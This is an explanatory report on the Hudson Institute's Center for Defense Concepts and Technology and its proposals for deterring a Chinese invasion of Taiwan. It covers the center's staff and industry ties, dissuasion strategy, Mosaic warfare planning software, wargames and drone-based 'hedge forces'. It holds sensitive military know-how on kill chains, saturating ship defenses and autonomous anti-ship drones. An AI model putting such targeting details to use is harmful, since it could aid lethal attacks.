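# The Hudson Institute's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology on military AI and competition with China

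## The center, its authors and the problem of defending Taiwan

The Center for Defense Concepts and Technology is a research group at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that the strategist Herman Kahn founded in 1961. Its researchers study how AI, software and uncrewed vehicles change the way armed forces fight, and what the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) should buy and reorganize as a result. Much of their work concerns a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the self-governing island about 100 miles off China's coast that Beijing claims as its own. They argue that the United States can no longer prevent such a war simply by being stronger, and that it should field forces that Chinese commanders find hard to predict and disable, and keep changing those forces.

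Hudson founded the center in 2020. In the announcement, *Hudson Launches New Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*, Hudson's chief operating officer, John Walters, said the center aimed to keep American and allied militaries competitive with increasingly capable rivals. Its first research subject was the role of information and decision-making in war. The founders argued that US forces had relied too much since the Cold War on attrition, or wearing an enemy down by destroying its forces. They wanted more emphasis on maneuver and on making better decisions than the enemy.

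### The people and their outside ties

Bryan Clark, the director, is a retired Navy submariner. According to his Hudson Institute biography, *Bryan Clark*, he spent seven years on the Navy's headquarters staff, served as special assistant to the chief of naval operations, and then worked from 2013 to 2019 at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank. Timothy Walton, who works on logistics, air defense and the military balance in the Pacific, also came from CSBA. Dan Patt is an aerospace engineer who cofounded and ran a warehouse-robot company, Vecna Robotics. He was also deputy director of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, where, according to the Hudson Institute's *Dan Patt*, he launched Mosaic Warfare, a concept in which many small units combine and recombine during an operation.

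DARPA has had ties to this work from the start. It sponsored the 2020 CSBA study of Mosaic Warfare that Clark and Patt co-wrote before the center existed, so Patt was assessing, with DARPA's money, an idea he had launched there. In April 2026 Clark discussed the center's latest report, on military adaptation, in *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an episode of From the Crows' Nest, the podcast of the electronic-warfare association the Old Crows. He spoke of having worked "with DARPA on this project", which does not establish who paid for it. Ian Crone, who co-wrote the report, is a former deputy director of another DARPA office and now works for the software company Palantir, according to the Hudson Institute's *Ian Crone*.

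Patt also had current business ties in February 2026, according to the biographies in *Flipping the Script*, a plan for redesigning the US Air Force (Walton and Patt, 2026). Patt supported strategy at STR, a national security technology company where Crone was once a senior vice president, and supported the automation and technology investments of the firm Thomas H. Lee Partners. The plan refers readers to the Hudson Institute's *2024 Annual Report* for information about Hudson's donors.

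It is unclear whether the founding advisory board still serves. Four of its seven members held company posts in 2020: Christian Brose at Anduril, which makes drones and the software that runs them; William Conley at the electronics maker Mercury Systems; John Evans at Carillon Technologies; and the retired general Tony Ierardi at Rebellion Defense. Mercury publicized Conley's appointment that October in a release still available as sUAS News' *Mercury's CTO Dr. William Conley Selected as Advisor* (2020). The Hudson Institute's *About the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology* lists the same members with the same job titles, but the page is undated, so it does not show that they advise the center now. The center still has contact with industry. It put executives from General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and the autonomous-boat maker Saronic on a panel at a June event, the Hudson Institute's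 *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), and Hudson invited sponsors for a related conference in 2027.

These ties matter because the center recommends buying more of what companies such as Anduril, Saronic and Palantir sell. Clark has made a similar complaint about the other side. At the Hudson Institute's launch discussion *A Requiem for Dominance* in August 2023, he said that people in Congress and the defense industry press for the traditional approach partly because industry can make money from it.

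### Kill chains, and where software enters them

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, along with the sensor, decision-maker and weapon that carry them out. The center also calls this an "effects chain", since the last step can be jamming or a missile strike. Walton and Patt's Air Force plan includes the parts needed for a simple kill chain. Suppose a Chinese landing ship is crossing the Taiwan Strait. A sensor on a balloon in the stratosphere detects the ship, and analysts or software identify and track it. A commander decides to attack and chooses a truck-mounted launcher within range. The launcher's crew receives the coordinates and fires an anti-ship missile, and a sensor then checks whether the missile hit.

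China can break this chain without touching the missile by shooting down the balloon, jamming the radio link or destroying the truck. Backups for these parts help only if they can work together. If any of three sensors can pass a target to any of four launchers, the commander has twelve possible chains and still has eight after losing a sensor. With only one sensor, the commander has four chains and loses them all if China disables it.

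A person steers a remote-controlled vehicle over a communications link, so jamming can leave it useless. An autonomous vehicle carries software that does part of the job without continual instructions, such as choosing a route or searching an area. It can keep going when the link fails, but nobody may be able to correct it if it mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. AI decision support is a program at the command post that compares the available sensors and launchers and proposes a pairing for the commander to accept or reject. The danger is that a hurried commander approves a bad proposal without checking it properly. An uncrewed vehicle doesn't necessarily use AI, since a person can steer it remotely, and AI can also help assign crewed ships, such as a destroyer with a crew of 300.

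### Why the authors think the old advantage has gone

The diagnosis starts with the spread of precision weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had guided weapons and data networks that its opponent could not match. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark, Crone and Patt describe these as ordinary equipment for every armed force today. On the podcast, Clark attributed this to commercial electronics: digital sensors, satellite communications, cheap computing and software-defined radios. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that attacked Red Sea shipping, assembled workable kill chains from such technology. US forces at first used expensive interceptors against the attacks and only later shifted to guns, electronic warfare and cheaper defenses. Clark also cited Iran, which could still close the Strait of Hormuz after weeks of American bombing.

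China has advantages that the Houthis and Iran lack. It would fight near home, against few opponents and with a huge industrial base, while the United States has commitments around the world. Clark and Patt conclude in *Campaigning to Dissuade* (2023) that "no realistic quantity of forces" would give the US military assured superiority in the Western Pacific. More recent shipbuilding figures are consistent with that conclusion. China built more than twice the naval tonnage of the United States in 2024–25 (Ruitenberg, *China built more than twice naval tonnage of US in 2024-25*, 2026).

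China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have also prepared for a particular opponent. Clark thinks the PLA expects the Americans to fight as they did against Iraq, with large-scale precision strikes that depend on satellites for intelligence and communications. Under its concept of "systems destruction warfare", the PLA plans to attack the few links that many American kill chains share: satellites, supply ships and forward bases.

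A force with few, costly units suffers most from this. Walton and Patt warn that Air Force aircraft would reach the Pacific gradually, that China could strike them on their airfields, and that an invasion might succeed before the Americans had worked through China's air defenses. The Air Force would then struggle to replace its losses. Warships are also hard to replace. The Hoover Institution's *The Surface Fleet* notes that they are expensive and slow to build, that American shipyards have little spare capacity, and that a ship usually serves for decades.

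The first step of this argument also applies to China, however. If cheap precision weapons endanger large, expensive targets, they also endanger an invasion fleet, which has to cross open water. Clark accepts that China could face a long, difficult war if Taiwan chose to keep fighting. This step is good evidence that the United States cannot dominate the waters around Taiwan, but it does not show that China can.

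### Dissuasion in place of dominance

Strategists usually distinguish two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that it will fail, and deterrence by punishment convinces it that the harm it suffers will outweigh its gains. Clark and Patt think both have lost credibility against an opponent as strong as China. They propose dissuasion, which means shaping Chinese leaders' expectations and preferences well before a crisis so that those leaders continue to see war as worse than the alternatives.

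Clark and Patt set out an early version in an April 2022 op-ed for Defense One, *The Pentagon Must 'Campaign' Against China, Not Hope for a Goal-Line Stand*. The US government had just published unusually detailed intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin had invaded anyway. They thought intelligence this good could support a longer effort, which the Pentagon's new National Defense Strategy called "campaigning" without explaining much about how it would work.

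In the 2023 report, Clark and Patt complain that the Pentagon has been building a force that convinces American defense leaders an invasion would fail, rather than one that convinces Chinese leaders. They say the US military should first estimate what Chinese leaders believe about their chances, then act, watch the response, revise the estimate and act again. For example, it might test their reaction by using an unfamiliar group of uncrewed boats and jammers in an exercise. If PLA units then changed their patrols or rehearsed a new defense, analysts would have a clue to what worried them, and planners could aim further actions at that concern.

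Two other efforts would support the probes. The first is to disrupt the way the PLA fights as well as attack its ships. US forces would confuse the PLA's picture of the battle with electronic and cyber warfare and unexpected combinations of forces, and would train units to operate without long-distance communications and supply. The second is to prepare for a long war, so that Beijing cannot count on a quick *fait accompli*. This would require sensors on allied territory, shared intelligence, allied and commercial factories, and equipment that slows an assault. Clark and Patt say that all this fits within current or future budgets, and they do not propose replacing today's force.

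The weak point is measurement, which they call the most important part. They warn that without it, campaigning becomes showmanship. They hope the kind of machine learning used to target online ads can detect meaningful changes in PLA behavior. But advertisers can see whether millions of people click, while the Pentagon would have to infer the beliefs of a few secretive leaders from patrols and exercises that may have other causes. Mike Studeman, a retired admiral and former commander of the Office of Naval Intelligence, was broadly sympathetic at the launch discussion but called China a hard target. He said that information does not move quickly or cleanly through China's system and that there is no guarantee a signal reaches the right person in time.

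Signals that reach Beijing can also frighten its leaders. Studeman said Beijing sees its neighbors' defensive measures as encirclement and pushes back harder, and he wanted Washington to reassure China that it was not trying to change Taiwan's status. Ezra Cohen, a former acting under secretary of defense for intelligence, thought war would be almost certain if China believed America sought regime change. It would be hard for the probes to raise doubts about an invasion, as they must, without feeding that belief.

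*Sharper* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), raises a different concern, that campaigning, broadly applied, could draw resources to less important regions and weaken the US position where it matters most. This criticism applies more to the Pentagon's loose use of the word than to Clark and Patt's plan, which is about Taiwan.

The center still supports denial more than some of its writing suggests. Clark and Patt wrote a Defense One op-ed titled "Six reasons the Pentagon should retire 'deterrence by denial'". Yet Walton and Patt say their 2026 Air Force plan would better deny China the first aims of an attack, and they judge each simulated force by whether it stops the landing. Dissuasion seems best read as an addition to denial, because Chinese leaders are unlikely to doubt an invasion plan that would obviously work.

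### The case for a larger force

Many officials and analysts conclude from the same Chinese buildup that the United States should build more. The Heritage Foundation's *Rebuilding America's Military* argues that the Navy should receive a larger share of the national budget to confront China and Russia. In return, the Navy would have to become a better customer and avoid repeating the delays and cost overruns of the Littoral Combat Ship, the Zumwalt-class destroyer and the Ford-class carrier. The resulting fleet would contest China's conduct at sea every day and be able to win a war.

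This is a serious position. Ships are visible, so deterrence would not depend on guessing what leaders in Beijing are thinking. They are also useful in other crises, and a bigger fleet can lose some ships and keep fighting. Parts of the military are asking for more ships. Altman (2026) reported in *USMC Says It Needs Nine More Amphibious Warships* that the Marine Corps said in November 2026 it needed 40 amphibious warships instead of 31. Altman added that the midterm elections had left the funding more in doubt.

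Clark and Patt reply that China can add forces near Taiwan faster than the United States can, so Washington would lose a race in numbers. More of the same units would also give the PLA more of the targets it has prepared for. In Walton and Patt's simulations, an Air Force with nearly 500 extra aircraft still failed to stop the invasion. A Hudson commentary, Forbes' *The Question for Seapower Advocates Is What Kind of Navy*, adds that a more adaptable fleet would leave China less sure which units and tactics it would face.

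The reply is a convincing argument against trying to restore dominance. It is weaker against the more modest claim that extra ships and missiles would make an invasion less likely to succeed, because the defenders need only stop a crossing, and a simulation of the Air Force by those who proposed the rival plan offers little evidence about a larger Navy. Clark and Patt also want the United States to keep improving its defense of Taiwan. They differ from Heritage mostly over where to spend additional money. *Righting the Ship* (Clark, Byrd and Patt, 2026) returns to that question and proposes a fleet designed to fit likely limits on money and sailors.

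### The main reports

- 2020: *Mosaic Warfare*, the CSBA study for DARPA that preceded the center.
- 2021: *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*, on command and control.
- 2023: *Campaigning to Dissuade*, on deterring China without dominance.
- 2024: *Hedging Bets*, on specialized, largely uncrewed "hedge forces".
- February 2026: *Flipping the Script*, on the Air Force.
- March 2026: *The Quick and the Dead*, on adapting faster than an opponent.
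- October 2026: *Resilient Reach*, on aerial refueling.
- November 2026: *Righting the Ship*, on the Navy's fleet.

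## How software would help commanders combine and direct forces

Clark and Patt want Chinese planners to worry about unfamiliar mixtures of boats, jammers and missiles. Such mixtures would also be hard for American commanders to run, because they would have to decide quickly, perhaps with no link to headquarters, which of many small units should do what. The center proposes giving these commanders planning software. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm 2020), a study sponsored by DARPA, explained the theory, described the software and tested a crude version in three wargames.

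### Fighting over decisions

In decision-centric warfare, a force tries to make better and faster decisions than the enemy and to make the enemy's decisions slower and worse. Such a force sinks ships mainly to create dilemmas, in which defending against one threat leaves the enemy open to another, rather than to win by attrition. Clark and colleagues cite the Second World War, when Allied deception and jamming kept German fighters and submarines from reaching their targets in time. They argue that German losses alone were not heavy enough to stop the Germans from operating.

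The theory draws on the American strategist John Boyd, who split military decisions into a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means working out what the enemy is doing and why. Clark and colleagues target this step because they think cheap sensors have made it almost impossible to stop an enemy from observing. For example, a Chinese satellite will see six uncrewed boats, but analysts may not be able to tell which carry missiles, which are decoys and which relay messages, especially if the boats can swap roles during the operation.

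Network-centric warfare, an earlier Pentagon idea, was also meant to improve decisions, but by centralizing them. One commander would see a whole theater of war and talk to every unit in it. That requires reliable communications, which China would jam. Decision-centric warfare is designed for links that will fail, so each commander controls whichever forces they can still reach.

In December 2020, Takahashi (高橋) complained in *軍事的意思決定概念の新旧比較分析*, a comparison of old and new decision concepts in a Japanese naval staff college journal, that the Mosaic reports did not explain consistently how they differed from earlier ideas. That criticism is fair when applied to the goal, which Boyd had decades before. The newer claim is that software can let a junior officer run a large and changing collection of small units.

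Confusing the enemy can also be dangerous. NUPI's *Mosaic Warfare* (2022), a Norwegian study, called the concept speculative and pointed to the risk of escalation. Clark and colleagues had conceded that an opponent might read an unclear American deployment as preparation for an attack, or as weakness, and strike first, and that allies might see a lack of resolve. They therefore recommended keeping familiar ships and formations alongside the new units in peacetime.

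Clark made another concession in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a chapter for a Japanese defense symposium in December 2021. He wrote that leaders are more likely to fight by attrition when their government's survival is at stake. The firepower and toughness of individual units could then matter as much as decisions. An invasion of Taiwan would threaten the survival of its government, and Chinese leaders might fear for theirs if the invasion failed. The theory may therefore have less to offer in the war that most concerns the center.

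### One order, step by step

Suppose a commander wants to knock out a coastal radar before dawn. This example is invented, but its steps follow the process that Clark and colleagues call human command and machine control.

1. The commander enters the task on a computer: what to do, where, when, how important it is and how much risk to accept. The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.
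2. The software finds the units it can reach despite jamming and keeps their number small enough for one person to manage. The commander decides which of them it may use.
3. The software asks each unit for a bid, an automatic reply that gives the unit's position, condition and useful equipment. It compares the bids much as Uber looks for a nearby driver with the right kind of car.
4. The software simulates combinations of units and proposes one or more courses of action. One might use two drones to jam the radar while an uncrewed boat fires a missile. Another might send decoys from the north and attack from the south.
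5. The commander accepts a proposal, or changes the task and runs the software again.
6. Staff officers send the orders, though the software might do this itself later on. If the links then fail, each unit uses its own sensors and a prediction of what the others are doing to coordinate with them. It reports back when it finishes or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about.

Narrow AI, meaning software built for one particular function, would be used mainly in the fourth step. A detailed physics simulation may take minutes when the commander has seconds, so Clark and colleagues propose machine-learning models that estimate a plan's chance of success by comparing it with past operations. Deep neural networks would need large amounts of data very similar to the real situation. Data on jamming enemy air defense radars is scarce and may come from imitation radars, so for that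 task they suggest statistical methods that need less data. An uncrewed vehicle might also use AI to recognize targets or avoid threats, but it would not need AI to receive an order and carry it out.

A person still sets the strategy, tasks and limits, decides which units are available, and chooses the plan. That person may not approve each shot, however, because Clark and colleagues expect units to operate autonomously once they have a task. A commander who has lost contact with a unit cannot call off its attack.

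### Counting the options

Optionality is the number of workable courses of action open to a commander. In remarks at a Hudson event in March 2021, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Optionality* (2021), Clark said that the side with more options can probably decide faster and perhaps better. He contrasted this with the Pentagon's habit of choosing one plan, giving it the resources it needs and using the rest elsewhere, which is efficient if the forecast is right. In the 2021 slides *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, Walton accepted that a decision-centric force gives up some efficiency to keep more options for later.

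A hypothetical example shows where the options come from. Three ships that each have a sensor, a command post and a weapon, but can't share data, give a commander three kill chains. If ten smaller units do the same work, with three as sensors, three as command nodes and four as weapons, and all of them can connect, the commander has up to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 kill chains.

Incompatible radios cut that total sharply. Suppose two sensors, two command nodes and three weapons use one type of radio, and the remaining sensor, node and weapon use another. The first group can form 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 chains and the second only one, so the total falls from 36 to 13. Fitting one of the first group's command nodes with both radios raises it to 19. A gateway that translates between the two types would restore all 36, but the total would fall again if the enemy jammed the gateway or shot it down.

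The armed forces do have this problem. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin 2024) gives the example of F-22 and F-35 fighters, which had to exchange data through specially equipped U-2 spy planes. Even with perfect radios, the count of 36 chains overstates the advantage of the smaller units. Some of the chains would be out of range, and all of them share four weapons, so the commander gets many more ways to attack but few additional attacks.

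### The three wargames

Clark and colleagues set their games in about 2035, and none of them was about Taiwan. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government fight off an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, they faced a regional power that was attacking American allies. The third and hardest was an attack on a network of radars, air defenses and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, during a wider war across the Indian Ocean.

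Two American teams played each scenario with forces of roughly equal capability. The Traditional team planned by hand and had the force that existing Pentagon plans would produce. The Mosaic team had more small and uncrewed units, which the organizers imagined buying with about $100 billion of future procurement money. Its command cell set the strategy, and its three planning cells used a simplified stand-in for machine control, a program that accepted typed orders, ran the auction among units and offered three courses of action. The program lacked the modeling and simulation that a real system would need.

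The organizers tested five hypotheses: that planners would come to trust the software, that Mosaic forces would be more complex and so confuse the enemy, that these forces would take more actions at once, that they would decide faster, and that their commanders would be better able to carry out a strategy.

Clark and colleagues measured complexity as the natural logarithm of the number of possible kill chains in a group of units. The three ships in the example above would score 1.1 and the ten connected units 3.6. In the third game, three-quarters of the Mosaic groups scored higher than three-quarters of the Traditional ones. But dividing ships into parts that can recombine raises this score almost by definition. It would be more useful to know whether the complexity confused an opponent, but the games could not test that because the enemy followed a script, which the organizers sometimes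 adjusted. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for future games with a live opponent.

The Mosaic planners launched more actions at once than the Traditional teams, and they issued orders sooner and with more consistent timing. The gap in actions narrowed in the third game, when returning players on the Traditional team concentrated on the overall plan and left the details to the crews of their ships and aircraft. Then their losses mounted and they had to think harder about tactics, and they took so long to plan their fifth turn that they had no time for a sixth.

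The Mosaic team had two advantages here unrelated to its forces. It had more people, which may have let it plan more tasks, and only it had the software. Its players regarded the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them. Clark and colleagues concede that the Traditional team might have planned faster with a modeling tool, though it would still have had to assemble its groups by hand.

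Both teams in the third game tried to overwhelm the enemy with simultaneous attacks, but only the Mosaic team reached its objectives. It lost more units than the Traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much. The Traditional team lost expensive ships and aircraft early, switched to one operation at a time, and was still attacking missile launchers in the final phase.

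Games like these can show whether people can work with a new kind of tool and suggest how a force might win, but they are a poor way to measure how much better it would do. The organizers changed the forces, the software and the size of the team together, so nobody can tell which change produced the result. Giving the software to a traditional force, and making a Mosaic force plan by hand, would have helped to separate the effects. The organizers also assumed that engineers had solved the four main technical problems: supplying small units, connecting them, building the machine control and making the vehicles autonomous. The 2020 study discloses most of these limitations. In the 2021 chapter, Clark cited the games as evidence of faster decisions at scale without repeating the caveats.

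### What changed in 2021

In their two Hudson reports of 2021, Clark, Patt and Walton kept the theory but shifted their focus from the vehicles to the organizations that would use them. In *Bryan Clark on the Future of War and Preparing for Gray-Zone Operations*, Hudson introduced one of them, *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*, as an answer to "gray-zone" pressure, or shows of force that stop short of war. The report focused on command and control, with the aim of having more options than the opponent.

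This was partly a criticism of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. Clark complained that JADC2 had concentrated on communications. A staff that can reach more units but still plans by hand will not have time to consider the extra combinations, and will probably fall back on doctrine that the enemy has studied. He thought the Pentagon had made good progress on smaller, more distributed forces and should turn to command software next.

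In *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt wanted the armed forces to rely on mission command, in which senior leaders set goals and officers in the field decide how to achieve them. The US military treats this as a fallback for units that have lost contact, but Clark and Patt would make it the normal method. Junior officers have no planning staff, and the software is meant to make up for that. To save time, it would use AI to adapt "playbooks" of earlier real or simulated operations. This may make plans quicker to produce, but it could also make them easier to predict, and Clark wanted tools that could go beyond doctrine and previous engagements.

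The Army, Navy and other services usually put forces together before units deploy, and each mostly combines its own. *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare*, which Hudson promoted in its *Weekend Reads* in July 2021, called for tailoring forces to a particular problem "close to the time of use", according to Hudson's summary. Clark proposed a "mission integration cell" on each regional commander's staff. The cell would keep testing new combinations against a few important problems and recombine forces when the benefit outweighed the burden of moving, supplying and protecting them. Walton listed a pilot of these cells among the measures in the 2022 defense authorization legislation.

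The Pentagon seems to have been slow to follow the advice on command. An article in War on the Rocks complains, much as Clark does, that the department has modernized control (the tools for directing and monitoring action) but neglected command (making decisions). In later work for the Hudson Institute, Clark and Patt asked the department to stop pursuing interoperability from the top down and instead integrate the specific kill chains its most important missions need.

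### Whether commanders should trust the plans

The players in 2020 quickly accepted the software, and Clark and colleagues treated this as support for their hypothesis about trust. The support is weak, because the games are better evidence that busy people will defer to a program than that they would be right to do so. Clark and colleagues report that players tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics "without significant question or analysis", although the program had no real simulation behind it. Players relied on a single score for each plan, which the organizers did not consider a true measure of a force's capability. A player who disliked all three proposals could not write a different plan and had to change the order and run the program again.

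Some players did ask questions, mostly about unfamiliar combinations. They wanted to see which communications links a plan needed, how the units would move and attack, and how much each unit contributed. These details would help an officer notice that a plan relies on a jammed radio link. They would not show why a machine-learning model predicts that the plan will work, because such predictions are hard to trace to the data behind them.

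This is a particular problem for the surprising plans the center values most. Clark and colleagues argue that an unorthodox plan with a lower calculated chance of success may do better in practice because the enemy will not expect it. But the less a plan resembles past operations, the less relevant data the model has, and the commander has little experience with such plans to help check the model's results.

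Clark and colleagues suggest introducing the software gradually. Commanders would first use it as an adviser and examine each proposal, then let it manage more of the work once it had a good record. That is sensible, but in peacetime the record would come mostly from exercises and simulations, so this approach also depends on how well the Pentagon tests its software. Checking proposals also takes time, and units may move away, lose contact or be destroyed while a commander revises an order and runs the program again. Clark and colleagues accept that revisions could reduce the speed advantage somewhat, but they expect the process to remain much faster than traditional planning.

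Their assumption that software could draft usable plans looks safer now than it did in 2020. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes AI that recommends actions and shortens decisions from days to minutes. A National Defense University article identifies adoption, not capability, as what limits the use of such tools. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, is more cautious about COA-GPT, an experimental planning aid. It can quickly generate several courses of action and reduce a staff's workload, but such systems can also overfit, learning patterns from their training data that do not hold elsewhere, and their reasoning is opaque.

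Speed was the easier part to demonstrate, in the wargames and since. *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, treats the main problem as knowing when commanders should trust a conclusion that a machine has helped to produce. It expects the advantage to come from exposing uncertainty, not from faster computation alone. The tool in the 2020 games gave the radar attack a single score. A tool built on the monograph's principle might instead warn the commander that the plan works only if the enemy has no second radar nearby, and the commander might then spend ten minutes finding out.

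## The forces proposed to stop an invasion of Taiwan

Planning software helps a commander only if useful units are close to the fight. In a sudden invasion of Taiwan, most American ships and aircraft would start hundreds or thousands of miles away, and the PLA has prepared to keep them there. The center therefore proposes stationing drones and missile launchers near Taiwan before a war, and operating most crewed ships and aircraft from farther away.

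### A minefield that moves

Clark and Patt named this kind of unit a hedge force in Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024), meaning a specialized, largely uncrewed force for one dangerous scenario that the general-purpose military handles badly. They argue in *Use “Hedge Forces” to Break the Pentagon’s Force-Structure Death Spiral* that each generation of ships and aircraft costs more to crew and maintain than the last, so the Pentagon keeps retiring more than it buys. Designing all of them to fight China, they say, would leave it with a small military suited to little else. A separate force for Taiwan would let it keep troops, amphibious ships and aircraft that matter more elsewhere. They estimate that buying and running such a force would cost about as much as two of the Navy's planned DDG(X) destroyers or one SSN(X) submarine.

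Clark and Patt give examples of vehicles that could help stop an invasion. In the air, small drones such as the Switchblade and Altius 700 would loiter over an area and dive on a target, or join a missile attack. On the surface, they suggest attack boats like Saronic's Cutlass and Ukraine's Magura V5. Underwater, a vehicle like the Speartooth would carry as much explosive as a torpedo beneath a ship's hull. Anduril, where one of the center's founding advisers worked, makes the Altius.

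These drones would wait in narrow "kill boxes" along Taiwan's coast and act as a mobile minefield. Some of the ships they hit would sink, but many would only slow down or drop out. That delay would give distant American forces time to act. Chinese escorts would also have to switch on their radars and fire at the drones, which would reveal their positions to aircraft and submarines carrying heavier weapons.

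Clark and Patt think the United States may not be able to deliver enough long-range missiles to stop the fleet without drones. China's rocket forces push American ships and aircraft back, and the weapons that can cover the extra distance are more expensive and less numerous. From 500 miles or more, US forces would have to find and hit the fleet at short notice while the PLA attacked their kill chains. China also expects this kind of attack.

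Their main evidence that drones can do this comes from the Black Sea, where Ukrainian attack boats sank more than half a dozen Russian ships and helped drive the rest to the far side of Crimea. This is good evidence that cheap boats can make coastal waters dangerous for a navy. But Ukraine had many months and faced a fleet that could withdraw, while a hedge force would have days to stop commanders who had already decided to accept heavy losses when they set out.

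### Crews at a distance

The center expects drones to need other forces to defeat an invasion. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a December 2025 article in the magazine Sea Power, Clark says that missile attacks by aircraft, submarines and surface ships must finish off the invasion fleet. He proposes a Navy with a crewed core fleet for most situations and hedge forces for the 5 percent of problems that would overstretch that fleet. Crewed ships would keep jobs that drones cannot do, such as search and rescue and counter-piracy, and people would still maintain, command and guard the drones between fights.

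Surface ships would struggle to get within firing range and survive, so Clark proposes a second hedge force of submarines and uncrewed missile boats for the first phase. Hudson's wargames and modeling suggested that 16 to 32 missiles per boat works best. A boat with fewer missiles often cannot get through a target's defenses alone and must coordinate with others, which is difficult under jamming. A bigger boat is easier to find, may be attacked before it has fired its missiles, and is valuable enough for the enemy to fire several salvos at it. The largest boat in the Navy's Modular Attack Surface Craft program would carry 16.

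By the summer of 2026, Clark was arguing against putting crewed and uncrewed units in the same formation. Fabey (2026), in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*, reported a briefing at which Clark said such teams waste the strengths of both. If a stealthy F-35 fighter flies with four drones that radar can easily see, the drones give away the fighter. Drones that were equally stealthy and had enough range to keep up would be too expensive to lose. Clark would rather have the two fight separately, with the drones going in first and the crews exploiting the confusion.

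The Navy is trying the arrangement Clark dislikes. In October 2026 an uncrewed vessel joined one of its carrier strike groups at sea for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to such vessels if the enemy sinks the ship controlling them. Separate formations avoid only part of that problem, because Clark also suggested that small crewed warships could lead hedge forces, and those ships would be obvious targets.

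### An Air Force in four parts

Walton and Patt apply the same idea to the Air Force in *Flipping the Script*. They start from One Force, a design the Air Force summarized publicly in 2024, and have each part of the service operate at a different distance from China and survive in a different way.

The Edge Force would serve as the hedge force. Its crews would drive truck launchers around places such as Okinawa and the Philippine island of Luzon, and would not need runways. A squadron would have about ten trucks, each carrying five or more anti-ship drones similar to the Iranian-designed Shaheds that Russia fires at Ukraine. Three squadrons firing together could launch 150 drones. Other Edge units would launch sensor balloons into the stratosphere and fire very long-range missiles at the radar planes and other valuable aircraft that support China's fighters.

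The Pulsed Force consists mainly of bombers and nuclear missiles. The bombers would fly from distant or well-defended bases and strike in occasional large waves. The Core Force is most of today's Air Force: fighters, tankers, transports and surveillance aircraft, spread over many airfields and available for crises elsewhere. Both need a basing plan called Resilient Airfields, which would concentrate shelters, fuel and air defenses at a few strongpoints and use lightly defended strips for short stays, instead of protecting every base equally.

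The case for the drones depends heavily on price. Walton and Patt assume that each would cost $125,000. At that price, 30 launchers with 450 drones and their support vehicles would cost less than one $100 million fighter. Even at three times that price, $125 million would buy 333 drones, compared with about 38 of the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles that American aircraft carry. The drones' warheads weigh only 100 to 200 pounds, enough to sink small vessels and damage or disable larger ones. Their more important job is to help the better missiles reach their targets.

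Suppose, for illustration, that the escorts can shoot down 150 incoming weapons before they have to reload. If bombers fire 60 missiles, the escorts stop them all. If the attack also includes 150 drones that the escorts can't tell from missiles, they face 210 targets with 150 shots, and about 17 missiles and 43 drones get through. If the escorts can tell them apart, they shoot the missiles first and only drones get through. The plan therefore needs jamming and decoys good enough to confuse the defenders, and Walton and Patt include both in their mixed attacks.

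### Which parts need autonomy

Much less of this depends on AI than the word "uncrewed" suggests. The balloons only have to steer and hold their position. The anti-ship drones need more AI because the fleet would move before they arrived. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 115 miles an hour and would take more than three hours to reach the Taiwan Strait from Okinawa. In Walton and Patt's design, a satellite or stealth aircraft provides the fleet's general location. The drone flies to a kill box, searches with cheap cameras and radio sensors, takes updates from other drones if the links work, and attacks a ship on its own.

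Clark and Patt say that hedge-force vehicles "would not need new advancements in AI or sensors" for this, because troop transports are slow and the boxes are small. The vehicles could operate with no human involvement after someone programs the rules of engagement. This removes the link that China would jam, but means that a person decides hours before the attack what counts as a target.

Recognizing a warship is easier than telling whether a civilian ship is carrying troops. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) point out in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study for CNAS, that the PLA plans to supplement its landing ships with requisitioned civilian vessels. To a cheap camera, a ferry full of soldiers may look just like one full of families trying to leave. Small kill boxes and warnings to shipping would reduce the risk of hitting civilians but not remove it. Clark suggests that a hedge force's response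 to aggression could be "potentially automatic", which might impress Beijing but would leave leaders no time to discover a false alarm.

The rest of the Air Force plan has older requirements. Bombers need missiles and tankers, fighters need usable runways, and the truck crews need permission to be on allied soil. Walton and Patt write that unless the Pentagon fixes the Army's shortage of missile defenses and the military's shortage of bulk fuel, "it is reasonable to expect defeat in a major war", whatever the Air Force changes.

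### The simulated invasion of 2035

Walton and Patt compared four air forces in a simulated invasion around 2035. The first followed current plans. The second added nearly 500 aircraft, more weapons and better readiness, at an extra cost of about $100 billion over a decade. The third used the same extra money for their balanced design, and the fourth gave up about 200 aircraft to pay for the most useful parts of that design. They counted the amphibious lifts, or shiploads, that China brought ashore, with 322 as the threshold for a successful landing.

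| | Current plan | More aircraft | Balanced design | Balanced, no added budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost over a decade | – | about $100 billion | about $100 billion | about zero |
| Chinese amphibious lifts | 380 | 341 | 139 | 205 |
| Landing succeeds | yes | yes | no | no |
| Share of US aircraft lost | 14% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Airfields fighters can use at the end | 45% | 35% | 95% | 75% |

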